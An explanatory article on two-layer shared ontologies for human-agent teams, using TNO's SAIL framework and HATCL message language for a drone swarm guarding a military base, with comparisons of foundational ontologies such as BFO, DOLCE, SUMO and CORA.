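# Shared Ontologies for Human-Agent Teams: General Top Layers and Domain-Specific Lower Layers

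## Human-agent teams, their messages and the idea of two layers

A human-agent team is a group of people and autonomous systems (robots, drones, software agents) that depend on each other to reach a common goal. The members send each other orders, questions and reports, which people and machines both have to interpret. An ontology can help with that. In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in some area and the relations between them. In work for TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) give a team two ontologies. The top ontology holds general concepts that every member uses, such as actor, plan, goal and action. The domain ontology beneath it holds the particular vehicles, tasks and places of a mission.

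### What coordination requires

Team members have to coordinate when one member's actions depend on another's. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for coordination. The members must agree, often tacitly, to work together, and they must be able to predict one another, redirect one another and maintain common ground.

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation all believe and know that they all believe. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, without which two pianists could not begin to settle on the same Mozart duet. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a display shared by the whole staff. The brigade commander still called one of his staff, because the display did not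 show him whether that person had noticed. Both may have known about the event, but the commander did not know that they both knew, so it was not yet common ground.

Predictability lets members plan around each other. For example, a commander who expects a drone to return for charging at six can cover the gap. Directability is the ability to redirect another member when conditions or priorities change, for instance by sending a drone from the fence to the road.

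These requirements come from the study of how people coordinate, and researchers have applied them to machines with small changes. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) starts from observability, predictability and directability, which it takes from Coactive Design, an earlier design approach. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) turned the same theory of joint activity into a questionnaire. They tested it and a second scale in three studies with 409 people, who worked with a language model, a decision-support system or an AI partner in a card game. The scores distinguished better cooperation partners from worse ones, which gives some support to the theory as an account of how people experience a machine partner. However, the questionnaire measures perceptions, so its scores don't show whether the teams also performed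 better.

When the parties have enough common ground, they reach mutual intelligibility, meaning that each can work out what the other means and is doing well enough to act on it. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts two accounts of how people manage this. In the first, from cognitive science, people recognise the plans behind each other's actions because they share conventions and knowledge of typical situations. In the second, from social science, plans derive from action in a particular situation and do not dictate it. A shared ontology relies heavily on conventions, so some of this dispute applies to it too.

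### A commander, a swarm and one order

The running example, from van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, is a swarm of surveillance drones that guards a small, temporary military base together with the base commander. In normal conditions the drones select their own sensors, coordinate their flight paths and choose what to report. The commander steps in when the drones detect an anomaly or cannot cope, often with little time and little idea of what has been happening. The team built this scenario in a simulator as a proof of concept, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how such a team would perform in the field.

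The commander orders, "Secure the area." A soldier would probably take "the area" to mean the ground around the compound, and would understand that the job is to look for anyone who might threaten the base, report them, and continue until told otherwise.

Suppose the drones take their commands in MAVLink, a common protocol for small drones. Under MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, a flight plan is a numbered list of items, each with a command number and up to seven parameters. In a navigation command, the last three parameters hold the position. A latitude of 69.69 degrees is sent as the integer 696900000. PX4's *VehicleCommand (UORB message)*, the command list of an open-source autopilot, includes an orbit command, number 34, with a radius in metres, a speed in metres per second, a setting for where the nose points, and a centre. The table compares the order with its closest equivalents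 in such commands.

| What the commander means | Nearest match in the drone's commands |
|---|---|
| The area | A centre and a radius; any boundary goes into a separate geofence plan |
| Keep watch over it | An orbit or a series of waypoints, plus a point for the camera to face |
| Until told otherwise | A command to loiter for an unlimited time |
| Look for people who may threaten the base | No parameter in the waypoint, loiter or orbit command |
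| The reply "area secured" | "Plan accepted" after the upload, then the number of each waypoint reached |

The order's duration has a direct counterpart in MAVLink, and a competent engineer could turn "the area" into a circle, but the purpose has no counterpart. A drone that flies its circle perfectly has executed every item in its plan, even if an intruder crosses the field below. The acknowledgement that MAVLink defines for an upload confirms only that the drone received and accepted the plan.

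The same problem arises with civilian drones. In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report on a December 2025 workshop of 47 experts from universities, industry and government. They write that an operator may think "deliver to the north entrance if weather is clear, otherwise wait", but current systems need low-level parameters that obscure this intent and make supervision brittle when conditions change. They call for shared representations that let people and machines reason about tasks in compatible terms, and estimate that the work will take three to five years. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but the experts build and fund such systems.

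### What an ontology contains

*Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models* (Guarino, 2021) defines a computational ontology as an artefact that expresses the intended meaning of a vocabulary in machine-readable form. It consists of classes, instances, relations and axioms. A class is a kind of thing, such as drone, and an instance is one individual of that kind, such as the drone UAV3. A relation connects things, as *performs* connects UAV3 to a patrol. An axiom is a statement that must hold for everything the ontology covers.

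Six classes are enough for a small version of the compound: actor, action, place, drone, patrol and no-fly zone. A designer might write these axioms for them:

- Every drone is an actor, every patrol is an action, and every no-fly zone is a place.
- Nothing is both an actor and an action.
- Only actors perform actions.
- Every actor has a call sign.

The first line makes drone a subclass of actor, and actor the superclass of drone. Logicians write this as Drone ⊑ Actor, which means that every instance of drone is also an instance of actor. Drones therefore inherit whatever holds of all actors, so every drone has a call sign, although nobody wrote that down for drones in particular.

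A reasoner is a program that derives such consequences from the axioms and the recorded facts. Given only the fact that UAV3 is a drone, it infers that UAV3 is an actor and has a call sign. It cannot supply the call sign, and a standard reasoner does not treat its absence from the record as an error. A reasoner also detects contradictions. Soldiers use "patrol" both for an activity and for the group of people who carry it out. If someone enters the north patrol as a patrol and then records that it performs a search of the road, the reasoner infers that the north patrol is both an action, because every patrol is one, and an actor, because only actors perform actions. Nothing can be both, so the reasoner reports an error, and a person has to decide which sense was meant.

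Two teams could each build a consistent ontology, one with patrol under action and the other with it under actor. *Ontology Interoperability* (2025) gives a real example from building automation, where "Meter" means a data point if its superclass is Point and a physical device if its superclass is Device. A class's meaning therefore depends partly on its position in the hierarchy, and a shared label does little to guarantee a shared meaning.

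The axioms' usefulness depends on how many readings they exclude. Guarino imagines two agents that use the word "service", one for an action and the other for a commitment. If both ontologies allow either reading, the agents can exchange the word without triggering an error, even though they mean different things. He calls this false agreement. A few extra axioms can separate the two readings.

### General concepts above, mission concepts below

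In the small ontology above, actor, action and place are general concepts, while drone, patrol and no-fly zone are specific to drones and military bases. In a two-layer ontology, everyone shares the general concepts, and each mission adds its own beneath them. Van Diggelen and colleagues also describe a ship's crew that hunts sea mines with a swarm of underwater vehicles. That team would need new classes for its vehicles and searches but could keep actor and action. The TNO design uses the two layers in HATCL, a message language for human-agent teams that is part of the SAIL software framework. Other top ontologies, including BFO, DOLCE and SUMO, aim to cover every subject, not only teamwork.

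Advocates expect layered ontologies to be easier to reuse. *A Multi-Level Architecture for Reusable Materials Ontologies* (2026) presents a layered ontology for ceramics and argues that a metallurgy or polymer project could replace the materials layer and keep the shared layers for laboratories, equipment and measurements. Advocates also expect different systems to interpret messages in the same way. *Fetch.ai* (2025), a company's description of its own agent platform, gives the example of traders' agents from different platforms that share the terms product, price and customer. Advocates also hope that ontologies will be easier to link. According to *Semantic Web* (2024), domain ontologies become more interoperable when their builders start from a foundational ontology or from a core ontology, which covers a field that several applications share. *My Ontologist* (2024), a paper about an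 AI assistant for writing BFO-style definitions, makes the much stronger claim that ontologies yield their benefits only when they extend a top-level ontology.

Critics expect problems with a general top layer. Concepts as general as object or process are hard to define because few simpler terms are left to define them with. Large top ontologies take a long time to learn, so a developer with a deadline tends to write the simplest local vocabulary that works and not connect it to anything else. There is also no neutral way to divide up the world, so a fixed set of categories may suit one group of users and get in the way of another. The social-science view that Suchman describes adds to this worry about rigidity. If people settle the meaning of an action partly on the spot, categories fixed before the mission will sometimes fail to capture it.

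Two of the hoped-for benefits, reuse and interoperability, can also conflict. Guarino points out that the makers of some widely used vocabularies deliberately leave their terms vague because vague terms are easier to reuse. But vagueness makes interoperability worse unless the users already agree on what the terms mean. A top layer that every team can adopt without argument may therefore resolve few of their differences over meaning.

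### Parsing, interpreting and understanding

An ontology covers the things a message is about, but does not by itself determine what the sender is doing with the message. A commander could send the content "UAV3 patrols the north fence" to inform a colleague, to ask whether UAV3 is patrolling there, or to get UAV3 to do it. Philosophers of language call informing, asking and requesting speech acts, which are things a speaker does by saying something. Agent languages mark the act with a performative, a separate part of the message with a value such as *inform*, *query* or *request*.

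*Fetch.ai* recounts that the designers of early agent languages took this from theories of human communication. They assumed that one agent cannot trigger a procedure inside another, as one piece of an ordinary program can, so an agent that receives a request can answer it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a commander who orders a drone back to the command post, but its battery is too low for the flight. They would rather have the drone point out the problem than try and fail.

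Saying that a machine "understood" a message can blur the difference between parsing the message and interpreting its terms. Suppose the commander requests UAV3 to patrol the north fence. Parsing the message means splitting it into parts such as the performative, the sender and the content. A missing bracket can make this fail, and an ontology can't fix that. Interpreting the terms means connecting "patrol" and "north fence" to the right concepts and individuals, which is the purpose of the two layers. This can fail even when the message is well formed, for example if UAV3's software classifies patrol as a kind of actor or has no entry for the north fence.

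Understanding the sender means knowing why the commander sent the message and what would count as a good response. Suppose a supply truck is due at the north gate and the commander wants to hear about anyone waiting near the road. UAV3 flies along the fence with its camera on the wire and does not report a parked car it passes. The software has parsed every field, and both sides attach the same concept to every term, but the commander does not get what the order was for. The top ontology has a concept for goals, so the commander could have sent the reason with the order if someone had thought to state it.

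## How a team member interprets a message using two layers

In the TNO design, software called SAIL (Social Artificial Intelligence Layer) turns the commander's order "Secure the area" into something a drone can execute. Van Diggelen and colleagues assume an autonomous system that can already do its task, such as planning a path or detecting objects, but has no skills for working with people. SAIL adds those skills as separate modules, so developers don't have to change the system's own capabilities.

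SAIL has three types of component: people, who work at control screens or wear devices such as smart watches; task-oriented AI, which does the flying, searching and detecting; and social AI modules, which sit between the two and handle the teamwork. One module might turn "Secure the area" into commands for the drones, and another might decide whether a sighting is worth interrupting the commander for. SAIL specifies the messages between components but not how each component works inside. The messages are in HATCL, the Human-Agent Teaming Communication Language, whose format doesn't determine whether the commander hears a message or reads it on a screen.

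### Four requirements for the language

HATCL's ancestor is FIPA-ACL, a language for software agents from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. A team that includes people needs more, so van Diggelen and colleagues add four requirements:

- HATCL must cover the different levels of abstraction at which people and machines process information. People make sense of a machine by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. The machine may simply choose the action with the highest expected reward. HATCL needs terms for both.
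- It must allow soft directives, which are orders that the receiver may question.
- It must express work agreements unambiguously. A work agreement is an explicit obligation or prohibition that one team member accepts towards another.
- It must let developers connect its terms to many kinds of system, from rule-based programs to neural networks. SAIL does this with semantic anchors, code that ties a term to a variable or function inside the system.

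Adding terms for both sides only partly meets the first requirement. For example, a drone might earn reward for each square metre it scans, while the commander's goal is that nobody reaches the fence unnoticed. If the vocabulary includes *goal* and *reward*, each side can refer to the other's concept, but a developer still has to define how the two concepts are related.

Soft directives matter because the drone sometimes has information that the commander doesn't. Besides the drone with a low battery, van Diggelen and colleagues describe one that would come under hostile fire on its way back to the command post. They want it to propose a better alternative if it can find one. Another drone is ordered to return while it still has to photograph an area of interest. Whether it should finish first probably depends on how long the photograph will take. If the drone is uncertain, it should discuss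 the problem with the commander.

Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the precise meaning of a soft directive is still hard to define. A definition would have to specify, for example, how low the battery must be before the drone may refuse, and whether it may delay its return by two minutes without asking. If the definition is vague on these points, the commander can't tell when an order will take effect, so the team gives up some predictability in exchange for better-informed responses.

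### Nine fields and ten performatives

A HATCL message has nine fields: performative, sender, receiver, in-reply-to, content, protocol, ontology, message ID and conversation ID. Most of them hold routing information. The content can be in a query language, a language for work agreements or a language for assertions. No field specifies which language is used, so the receiver presumably has to infer it from the performative.

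The performative has ten possible values, including *inform*, *query* and *request*. A sender uses *subscribe* to ask for updates on a topic, *propose* to offer a work agreement, *accept* or *reject* to answer the offer, and *cancel* to end an existing agreement. *Understood* and *not understood* acknowledge an *inform* message. Developers can add more performatives when an application needs them.

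Van Diggelen and colleagues define *not understood* as a reply acknowledging that a message arrived but that the receiver misinterpreted it. This definition is odd because a receiver that misinterprets a message usually doesn't know it. In practice, it can send this reply only for failures it notices, such as an unknown word.

### Reading a query with the two ontologies

The top ontology could relate actor, plan, goal and action in a simple way: actors have goals, a plan serves a goal, and a plan consists of actions that actors perform. With these relations, software can answer a question about UAV3's plan with a series of actions, whatever the mission is.

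TRADR, a European project on disaster-response robots in which TNO took part, used such relations to predict when a task was likely to fail. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's general model, in which an actor has capabilities, a task may require some of them, and events in the environment can disable them. For example, a robot needs its laser scanner to map a building, and heavy smoke can stop the scanner from working. The software can use these facts to warn the team that a planned mapping task is likely to fail. In an exercise with end users, TRADR's software agents successfully predicted such mismatches between tasks and capabilities, and the participants found the warnings useful.

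Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the domain ontology as containing specific instances, but it also needs classes because, in their own example, a person (Hum1) asks an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV1) about vehicles in general. The table lists what the receiver needs to interpret each field.

| Field | Value | What interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | Query | HATCL's definition of a query; neither ontology |
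| Sender | Hum1 | The domain ontology identifies an individual person; the top ontology supplies *actor* |
| Receiver | UGV1 | The domain ontology identifies an individual ground vehicle; the top ontology supplies *actor* |
| In-reply-to | (empty) | Nothing; the query does not answer an earlier message |
| Content | $.vehicles.* | The query language explains the symbols; the domain ontology explains "vehicles" |
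| Protocol | (empty) | Nothing; the message names no protocol |
| Ontology | military_ont | The receiver uses this name to find the right domain ontology |
| Message-ID | msg13 | Message handling; a reply can cite this label |
| Conversation-ID | cnv-2 | Message handling; the label groups the messages of one exchange |

The content resembles JSONPath, a notation for selecting parts of a structured record. The dollar sign stands for the whole record, "vehicles" for one part of it, and the asterisk for every item in that part. UGV1 would answer with an inform message that lists the vehicles, has msg13 in its in-reply-to field, and belongs to conversation cnv-2.

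Most of the interpretation here depends on the domain ontology, which must define whether "vehicles" includes drones, a civilian car parked near the fence, or UGV1 itself. The top ontology matters more when a question covers several kinds of team member. If Hum1 asks which actors are free to go to the gate, the software can include soldiers, drones and ground vehicles, because the domain ontology places all of them under "actor".

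Van Diggelen and colleagues write that the two ontologies enable actors to parse messages, although "interpret" is the better word. Their example would not parse as printed because it lacks a comma after the content and a closing quotation mark after "Conversation-ID", which are surely misprints.

### A prohibition as a work agreement

A work agreement has four main parts. The debtor is the actor who owes something to another actor, the creditor. The antecedent is the condition under which the debt applies, and the consequent is what the debtor must then do or avoid. In one example from van Diggelen and colleagues, UAV 3 must not fly above the village. They don't name a creditor, so this section assumes it is the commander, Hum1.

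Work agreements rest on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It writes O(*a*) for "*a* is obligatory", and it can express a prohibition as an obligation not to do something. With the parts in the order creditor, debtor, antecedent, consequent, the agreement becomes:

⟨Hum1, UAV3, always, O(not: fly above the village)⟩

| Part | General terms | Domain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor | Actor | Hum1, commander |
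| Debtor | Actor | UAV3, drone |
| Antecedent | Always | None |
| Consequent | Prohibition, action | Fly, village |

The word "above" could belong to either layer, but it needs a definition that specifies whether the ban applies at every altitude and whether it covers the gardens beyond the last house.

The division makes part of the software reusable. A module that tracks agreements only has to represent that some actor must not perform some action. A mine-hunting team could keep that module and replace "fly" and "village" with its own terms. However, determining whether UAV3 is above the village requires a map and the domain terms.

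An agreement begins as a proposal, which the receiver may accept or reject. Once the debtor accepts it, the agreement is binding whenever the antecedent is true. The debtor satisfies the agreement by delivering the consequent before a deadline and violates it by failing to. The actors involved can generally cancel an agreement unless higher rules prevent it.

Obligations fit this life cycle better than prohibitions do. If UAV3 must send a report by noon, it satisfies the agreement when it sends the report. A drone can violate a ban on flying above the village at any time, but it never finishes complying if the ban has no end date. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues give the consequent an optional lifespan, after which the agreement no longer applies. If the lifespan is one mission, the software could record the ban as satisfied when the mission ends.

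They also separate accepted agreements from active ones. An agreement is accepted when both sides have committed to it, and active when its antecedent is also true. The agent or program that carries out the debtor's commitment judges whether the antecedent is true, so a wrong judgment can hide a failure. In another example from van Diggelen and colleagues, UGV 2 must notify the human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target. If UGV 2's detector mistakes an armed man for a farmer, the agreement never becomes active, and the software records no violation even though the worker did not receive the warning the agreement was meant to provide.

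Van Diggelen and colleagues call acceptance of a work agreement completely voluntary, but they also want to use work agreements for rules of engagement, which the system has to obey, and for military doctrine that lasts as long as the system does. A drone can hardly be free to reject either. Both fit better under their category of policies, which apply to a whole set of actors and are more like laws than contracts. SAIL's development environment lets an engineer configure a set of fixed agreements, so some of SAIL's agreements are simply rules.

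Firefighters tried agreements of this kind in TRADR's exercises, using a settings screen where they could accept or change each one. According to Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, the firefighters agreed that a team needs explicit rules about communication and the division of tasks, but team leaders differed over the settings. Leijnse (2021), in *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, extended the formal model to more than two actors. Her agreements covered whom to involve, what type of notification to send, and whether a robot should take over a task. Eleven specialists in human-agent teaming and 13 firefighters took part. She concluded that such agreements would probably improve team performance on decisions that involve human values. Her evidence came from participants' ratings and a simulation, so it is stronger support for the idea's plausibility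 than for its effect on a real fire crew.

### Messages as small agreements

Van Diggelen and colleagues interpret many HATCL messages as work agreements too. They describe a request, for instance, as a single-purpose agreement. Their worked case is an inform message, which they translate as:

⟨Actor₁, Actor₂, upon receiving this message, O(send information of type *x* to Actor₁)⟩

In this translation, Actor₂ receives the message and must then give Actor₁ some information, which would be correct for a query. With an inform message, Actor₁ supplies the information and Actor₂ has to send at most an acknowledgement, so the translation is probably a slip. For *subscribe*, the same consequent would work with a recurring antecedent, such as "whenever new information of type *x* arrives".

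If a developer implemented the formula as printed, Actor₂ would answer each report with a report of its own. Since that answer is also an inform message, Actor₁ would then have to send another, and the exchange would never end.

### The 2021 version

Haije, van der Waa and Veltman (2021), in *Connecting AI and HMT innovations*, describe a second version of SAIL, which TNO rebuilt from the ground up. The first version was a container for many social functions that depended on each other. The second is mainly a translation server, to which each autonomous system and each user interface connects. Three protocols determine which replies may follow a message:

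- After an inform or cancel message, the receiver replies with Understood or Not-Understood.
- After a query, the receiver replies with Not-Understood, Reject or Inform. An Inform reply starts the first protocol, so the sender of the query then has to acknowledge the answer.
- After a propose or subscribe message, the receiver replies with Not-Understood, Reject or Accept.

The server automates part of this by sending Not-Understood itself if a message's content is outside the shared ontology or the receiver does not respond in time. It can't accept a proposal on a team member's behalf, because only an explicit reply shows that the member has committed. Haije and colleagues suggest that the server could eventually send some rejections too, if its ontology recorded what each member can currently do.

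The protocols only partly support soft directives. None of the three includes requests, which carry the commander's orders. The researchers also wanted receivers to be able to follow a rejection with a counterproposal, but had not yet implemented this. The drone that knows a safer way back could therefore reject a proposal, but could not yet counter with the safer route.

The software's replies also blur the difference between not understanding a message and being unable to act on it. The two replies it uses most are Accept, which the memo explains as "understood and OK", and NotUnderstood, which it explains as "could not handle the request". A drone with a flat battery may understand an order but be unable to carry it out. If it replies NotUnderstood, the commander may rephrase the order when they should send a different drone. The protocols contain a Reject message that would fit better,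 but developers have to use it consistently.

Haije and colleagues also gave each performative more specific message types with fixed contents, so a developer who receives a message knows exactly what is in it. There are 15 kinds of inform message. A DetectionInform, for example, always contains a label, a confidence, an image and a detection ID. Other types, such as GoalInform, PlanInform and ActionInform, are named after the general concepts. PointCloudInform carries the raw geometry from a robot's sensors.

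Fixed message types limit flexibility. DetectionInform, for example, has no field for the position of whatever the system detected, which a commander guarding a base would surely want. To include it, a developer has to ask for a change to the message type or for a new type. As a partial workaround, the team added a looser kind of message that lets a developer query a system for information the fixed types leave out. A system that lacks the information ignores the query.

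Every message passes through one server, so the whole team loses translation if that server fails. Haije and colleagues acknowledge that this makes SAIL more brittle than a decentralised design, in which members within range of each other could keep communicating. This would matter most for teams such as the mine hunters, whose underwater vehicles are often out of contact.

### One message that succeeds and one that fails

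Suppose the commander has asked to hear about anyone wearing a particular logo. Haije and colleagues use this request to explain translation: to the commander it is one idea, but to the drone it is the detection of a person in combination with the detection of a logo. UAV3 then spots such a person near the north fence, and the report travels as follows:

1. UAV3's detection software produces a label, a confidence and an image.
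2. UAV3's connection to SAIL packs these into a DetectionInform message, adds a detection ID and names the commander as the receiver.
3. The server finds the concepts in the shared ontology. It translates the combined detection back into the commander's terms.
4. The commander's screen shows the image with a caption such as "Person with the logo you asked about".
5. The commander's side replies Understood.

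The domain ontology supplies UAV3, the person and the logo. The top ontology adds less, mainly that UAV3 is an actor and can therefore send reports and receive new tasks.

In the last step, Understood means that the receiver has successfully processed the information, but the receiver in SAIL is a connected interface. If the interface replies as soon as it displays the image, the commander may not have looked yet. Several soldiers with the same role and the same kind of handheld device may also share one connection, so UAV3 cannot tell from the reply which of them saw the report. The brigade commander in the Army exercise had the same problem with the shared display.

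Suppose UAV3's software tries to find out how busy the commander is before it interrupts, by sending a query about the commander's cognitive workload. Haije and colleagues give cognitive workload as an example of a concept that a team may not share. The server doesn't find it in the ontology, so it immediately replies Not-Understood without forwarding the query to the commander's interface. The exchange takes two transmissions instead of the usual four (from UAV3 to the server, on to the interface, and back by the same route). The failure is quick and visible, and UAV3 can try something else. It could send a TaskQuery for the commander's current task and estimate from the answer whether to wait.

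A message can also pass every check and still be misunderstood. In another example from the memo, an operator wants a street searched "safely". The autonomous system has no concept of safety, but it has a setting that keeps it at least one metre from any vehicle, and SAIL can translate "safely" into that setting. If the operator was worried about people at the windows, the system would still accept the task, because the term is in the ontology and the translation exists. Automatic Not-Understood replies catch missing terms, but they would not catch this misunderstanding.

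### What the prototype showed

Van Diggelen and colleagues built the drone scenario in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a three-dimensional model of the compound and threats around it. The simulated drones could navigate, plan paths, detect objects, stream video and identify threats. SAIL added five teaming functions, including work agreements and proactive communication, in which the system itself decides whether to tell the commander something.

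In proactive communication, a semantic anchor publishes each event from a drone as a HATCL message. One module scores the event's relevance, giving a possible hostile contact a higher score than a friendly civilian and a high score to anything the commander has asked about. A second module estimates how busy the commander is and what they already know. A third uses both results to decide whether to report the event and, if so, whether to use text or voice.

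The commander sat at three large displays and could speak, type or touch a screen to communicate with an avatar that represented the swarm. When there were no problems, the displays showed little besides the avatar. When a drone found a suspicious contact, the camera feeds opened so that the drone and the commander could classify it together. The feeds closed once the issue was settled.

The demonstration shows that developers can connect the design's many modules into a working system. Van Diggelen and colleagues report no measurements from it, such as how many messages the drones or the commander misinterpreted, or how long the commander needed to catch up after an alarm. They also don't compare the system with one that lacks the shared ontologies, so the demonstration can't show what the two layers contributed. They left validation methods to future work. They built only the surveillance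 case, and used the mine-hunting team and a third scenario, in which a soldier and a robot search houses, to analyse requirements. The prototype therefore did not test whether the top ontology works in another domain.

Haije and colleagues report no user study of the second version. They had not yet tested in practice whether separate social modules could plug into the server, and they were unsure whether such software can offer services that are useful across many different teams.

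In TRADR, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues evaluated a related design with end users, using an ontology of actors, tasks and missions to track who was doing what. The automatic tracking did not trigger during the missions, so the researchers worked out afterwards what it would have recorded in two of them. In one, the team members had entered 23% of the tasks and updates by hand, and the model would probably have captured 73%. In the other, the figures were 56% and 88%. These results concern task tracking more than the interpretation of messages.

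The same evaluation tested speech recognition meant to turn the team's spoken words into structured messages, and the researchers call the results disappointing. They had little data to train it on, the users did not follow the proposed way of speaking, and the team's tasks and phrasing had changed since the earlier exercises.

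## Choosing the top ontology

A team can write its own top ontology or adopt an existing one, and the options range from four terms to thousands. TNO's top ontology consists of actor, plan, goal and action. The IEEE 1872 standard supplies general terms for robots. Foundational ontologies such as BFO, DOLCE and SUMO are meant for every subject, and DOLCE has a lighter version, DUL. OntoAgent, a software architecture for agents that use language, has an ontology of around 9,000 concepts and a lexicon that links words to them.

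The table shows how a developer might model one case in each top ontology. In this case, UAV3 patrols the compound's north fence, and the goal is that nobody reaches the fence unnoticed.

| Top ontology | UAV3 | The patrol | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team vocabulary | Actor | Action | Goal |
| IEEE 1872 | Robot, which is both a device and an agent | Task, in a later part of the standard | No class in the 2015 core |
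| BFO | Material object | Process | No class; an extension treats it as information |
| DOLCE | Physical object, either agentive or non-agentive | Event | No specific class; a mental or social object |
| DUL | Physical agent | Action that carries out a task | Description of a situation that an agent desires |
| SUMO | Device, and perhaps also an agent | Process | Statement of the patrol's purpose |
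| OntoAgent | Object | Event, with a script for its steps | Entry on the drone's agenda of goals |

### Placing the team vocabulary under a foundational ontology

Developers and soldiers can learn the four terms actor, plan, goal and action in minutes, and these terms match much of what team members tell each other. But they leave out much of the compound, including the fence, the battery and the smoke that blocks a camera's view. Every developer who needs one of these has to add a class for it, and two developers may well define that class differently.

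The team's terms are also less general than object and process. UAV3 is an object that acts, but some objects, such as the fence, never do. A patrol is a process that someone performs, but nobody performs a battery's slow discharge. A plan is one of many kinds of information. The team can therefore place its vocabulary under a foundational ontology, for example with the axioms Actor ⊑ Object and Action ⊑ Process.

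This gives the fence and the battery a place, and it also gives the team some axioms that it doesn't have to write itself. In BFO, DOLCE and SUMO, nothing is both an object and a process. Since every actor is an object and every action is a process, a reasoner can derive that nothing is both an actor and an action. It would then catch a mix-up between the two senses of "patrol" even if the team forgot to write an axiom against it.

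A foundational ontology also constrains relations. *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying* (2018) gives the example that a process can be part of another process but not part of an object. A record that makes a search part of UAV3 would therefore be an error, but the search could be part of the patrol. Team members can keep using the four terms in their messages, and only the developers need to work with the layer above.

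### What the robotics standard covers

IEEE published its core standard, IEEE 1872, in 2015. It includes the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation (CORA), which uses SUMO as its top ontology and defines a robot as a device that is also an agent. In CORA, UAV3 is a robot and the swarm is a robot group. IEEE 1872.2 (2021) extends the core to autonomous robots. The patrol fits best in IEEE 1872.1 (2024), which covers robot tasks.

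CORA mostly covers robots and their surroundings, so it offers much less for the commander's side of the team. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) states that frameworks like CORA help robots share knowledge but cannot support natural communication with people. The paper presents its own alternative and does not test CORA, but the claim is plausible because a definition of *robot group* does not help software interpret "Keep an eye on the fence." A team that adopted CORA would still need terms for goals, work agreements and the commander's requests.

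### How the foundational ontologies differ

Most foundational ontologies separate things that last through time, such as a drone, from things that unfold over time, such as a patrol. They differ more over plans, goals, places and roles.

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) has been in development since around 2002 as a top layer for scientific data. Developers can use an online tool to find the right BFO class for an entity by answering questions, one of which is whether several bearers can hold copies of the entity. For the patrol plan the answer is yes, because a developer can copy it from UAV3's memory to UAV2's. That makes the plan a "generically dependent continuant" in BFO, meaning it needs some bearer but no particular one. BFO has no class for information, so the terms for plans and goals come from an extension, the Information Artifact Ontology.

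DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, dates from the early 2000s and starts from how people think and talk. Keet and Khan (2022), in *Foundational Ontologies*, explain that DOLCE allows entities that depend on human thoughts and beliefs, while BFO aims to represent entities that do not. They think this difference rarely matters in practice. A developer can load both ontologies into one file in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and the difference in philosophy will not show up in the logic.

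But the logic can detect a clash in content. Keet and Khan note that BFO, DOLCE and a third ontology, GFO, all have a class called "temporal region". The classes have similar descriptions but different positions in the three hierarchies, so merging them would produce contradictions. Places can cause similar trouble. According to *Foundational ontologies in action*, the introduction to a 2022 journal issue that compares seven of these systems, places are concrete things in BFO and abstract ones in DOLCE. If one team defines a no-fly zone under BFO and another defines the same zone under DOLCE, someone has to reconcile the definitions before the teams can combine their data.

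DUL (DOLCE+DnS Ultralite) is the closest of the foundational ontologies to a team vocabulary because it has classes for agents, plans, goals and actions. It also separates a task from the action that carries it out. "Patrol the north fence" is a task that the plan defines, and UAV3's flight at six o'clock is one action that carries out that task. This helps with progress reports, because when UAV3 reports that it has completed the patrol, the commander needs to know whether it means one flight or the whole task.

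SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is broader than BFO or DOLCE and includes everyday classes such as *device*. It also distinguishes agents, which can act and produce changes, from cognitive agents, which can reason and make plans. A developer can therefore classify the drone as an agent without classifying it as a cognitive agent.

Suppose UAV3 leaves the fence to recharge and UAV2 takes over ten minutes later. During the gap, the commander may ask who is guarding the north fence, and the answer should be "nobody". In BFO, a role exists only while something has it, so the developer would have to represent the empty post in another way, perhaps as an entry in a duty roster. In DUL, a role is a concept, which can exist while nobody fills it. *Foundational ontologies in action* includes a similar case in its comparison, in which a teacher resigns at the start of spring break and the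 replacement starts after the break.

Even after a team chooses one of these ontologies, its developers may use it in different ways. The journal issue came about because its organisers had noticed that engineers working on the same topic could start from the same foundational ontology and still produce "mutually inconsistent models". They attribute this to abstract documentation and a lack of step-by-step guidance. For example, one engineer might model guard duty as a role that UAV3 has, and another as a process that UAV3 takes part in. Experts do not always agree on the right BFO class either.

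### A large ontology tied to a lexicon

OntoAgent's designers wanted software that can interpret ordinary language, which requires many more concepts. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (McShane, English and Nirenburg, 2022) describes a hierarchy of objects and events, each with an average of 15 properties. A property's values can be more or less strict. For the event *surgery*, the default agent is a surgeon, any physician is normal, and any other human is possible but unusual. A developer could treat *patrol* in the same way, with a soldier as the default agent, a surveillance drone as a normal one, and a supply vehicle as a possible but unusual one.

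The lexicon connects words and phrases to these concepts, and the properties help the software choose between meanings. In "The surgeon just started the operation", the subject makes surgery more likely than a military operation. The same method could separate the two senses of "patrol", a group of soldiers and an activity, because only the group can eat lunch.

Alternate labels can do some of this without a full lexicon. A presentation by the DoD/IC Ontology Working Group (2024), a joint body of the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, recommends them for synonyms and for terms from other languages or fields. A soldier could then write "drone" or "UAV" and reach the same class. These labels don't help when one word has several meanings.

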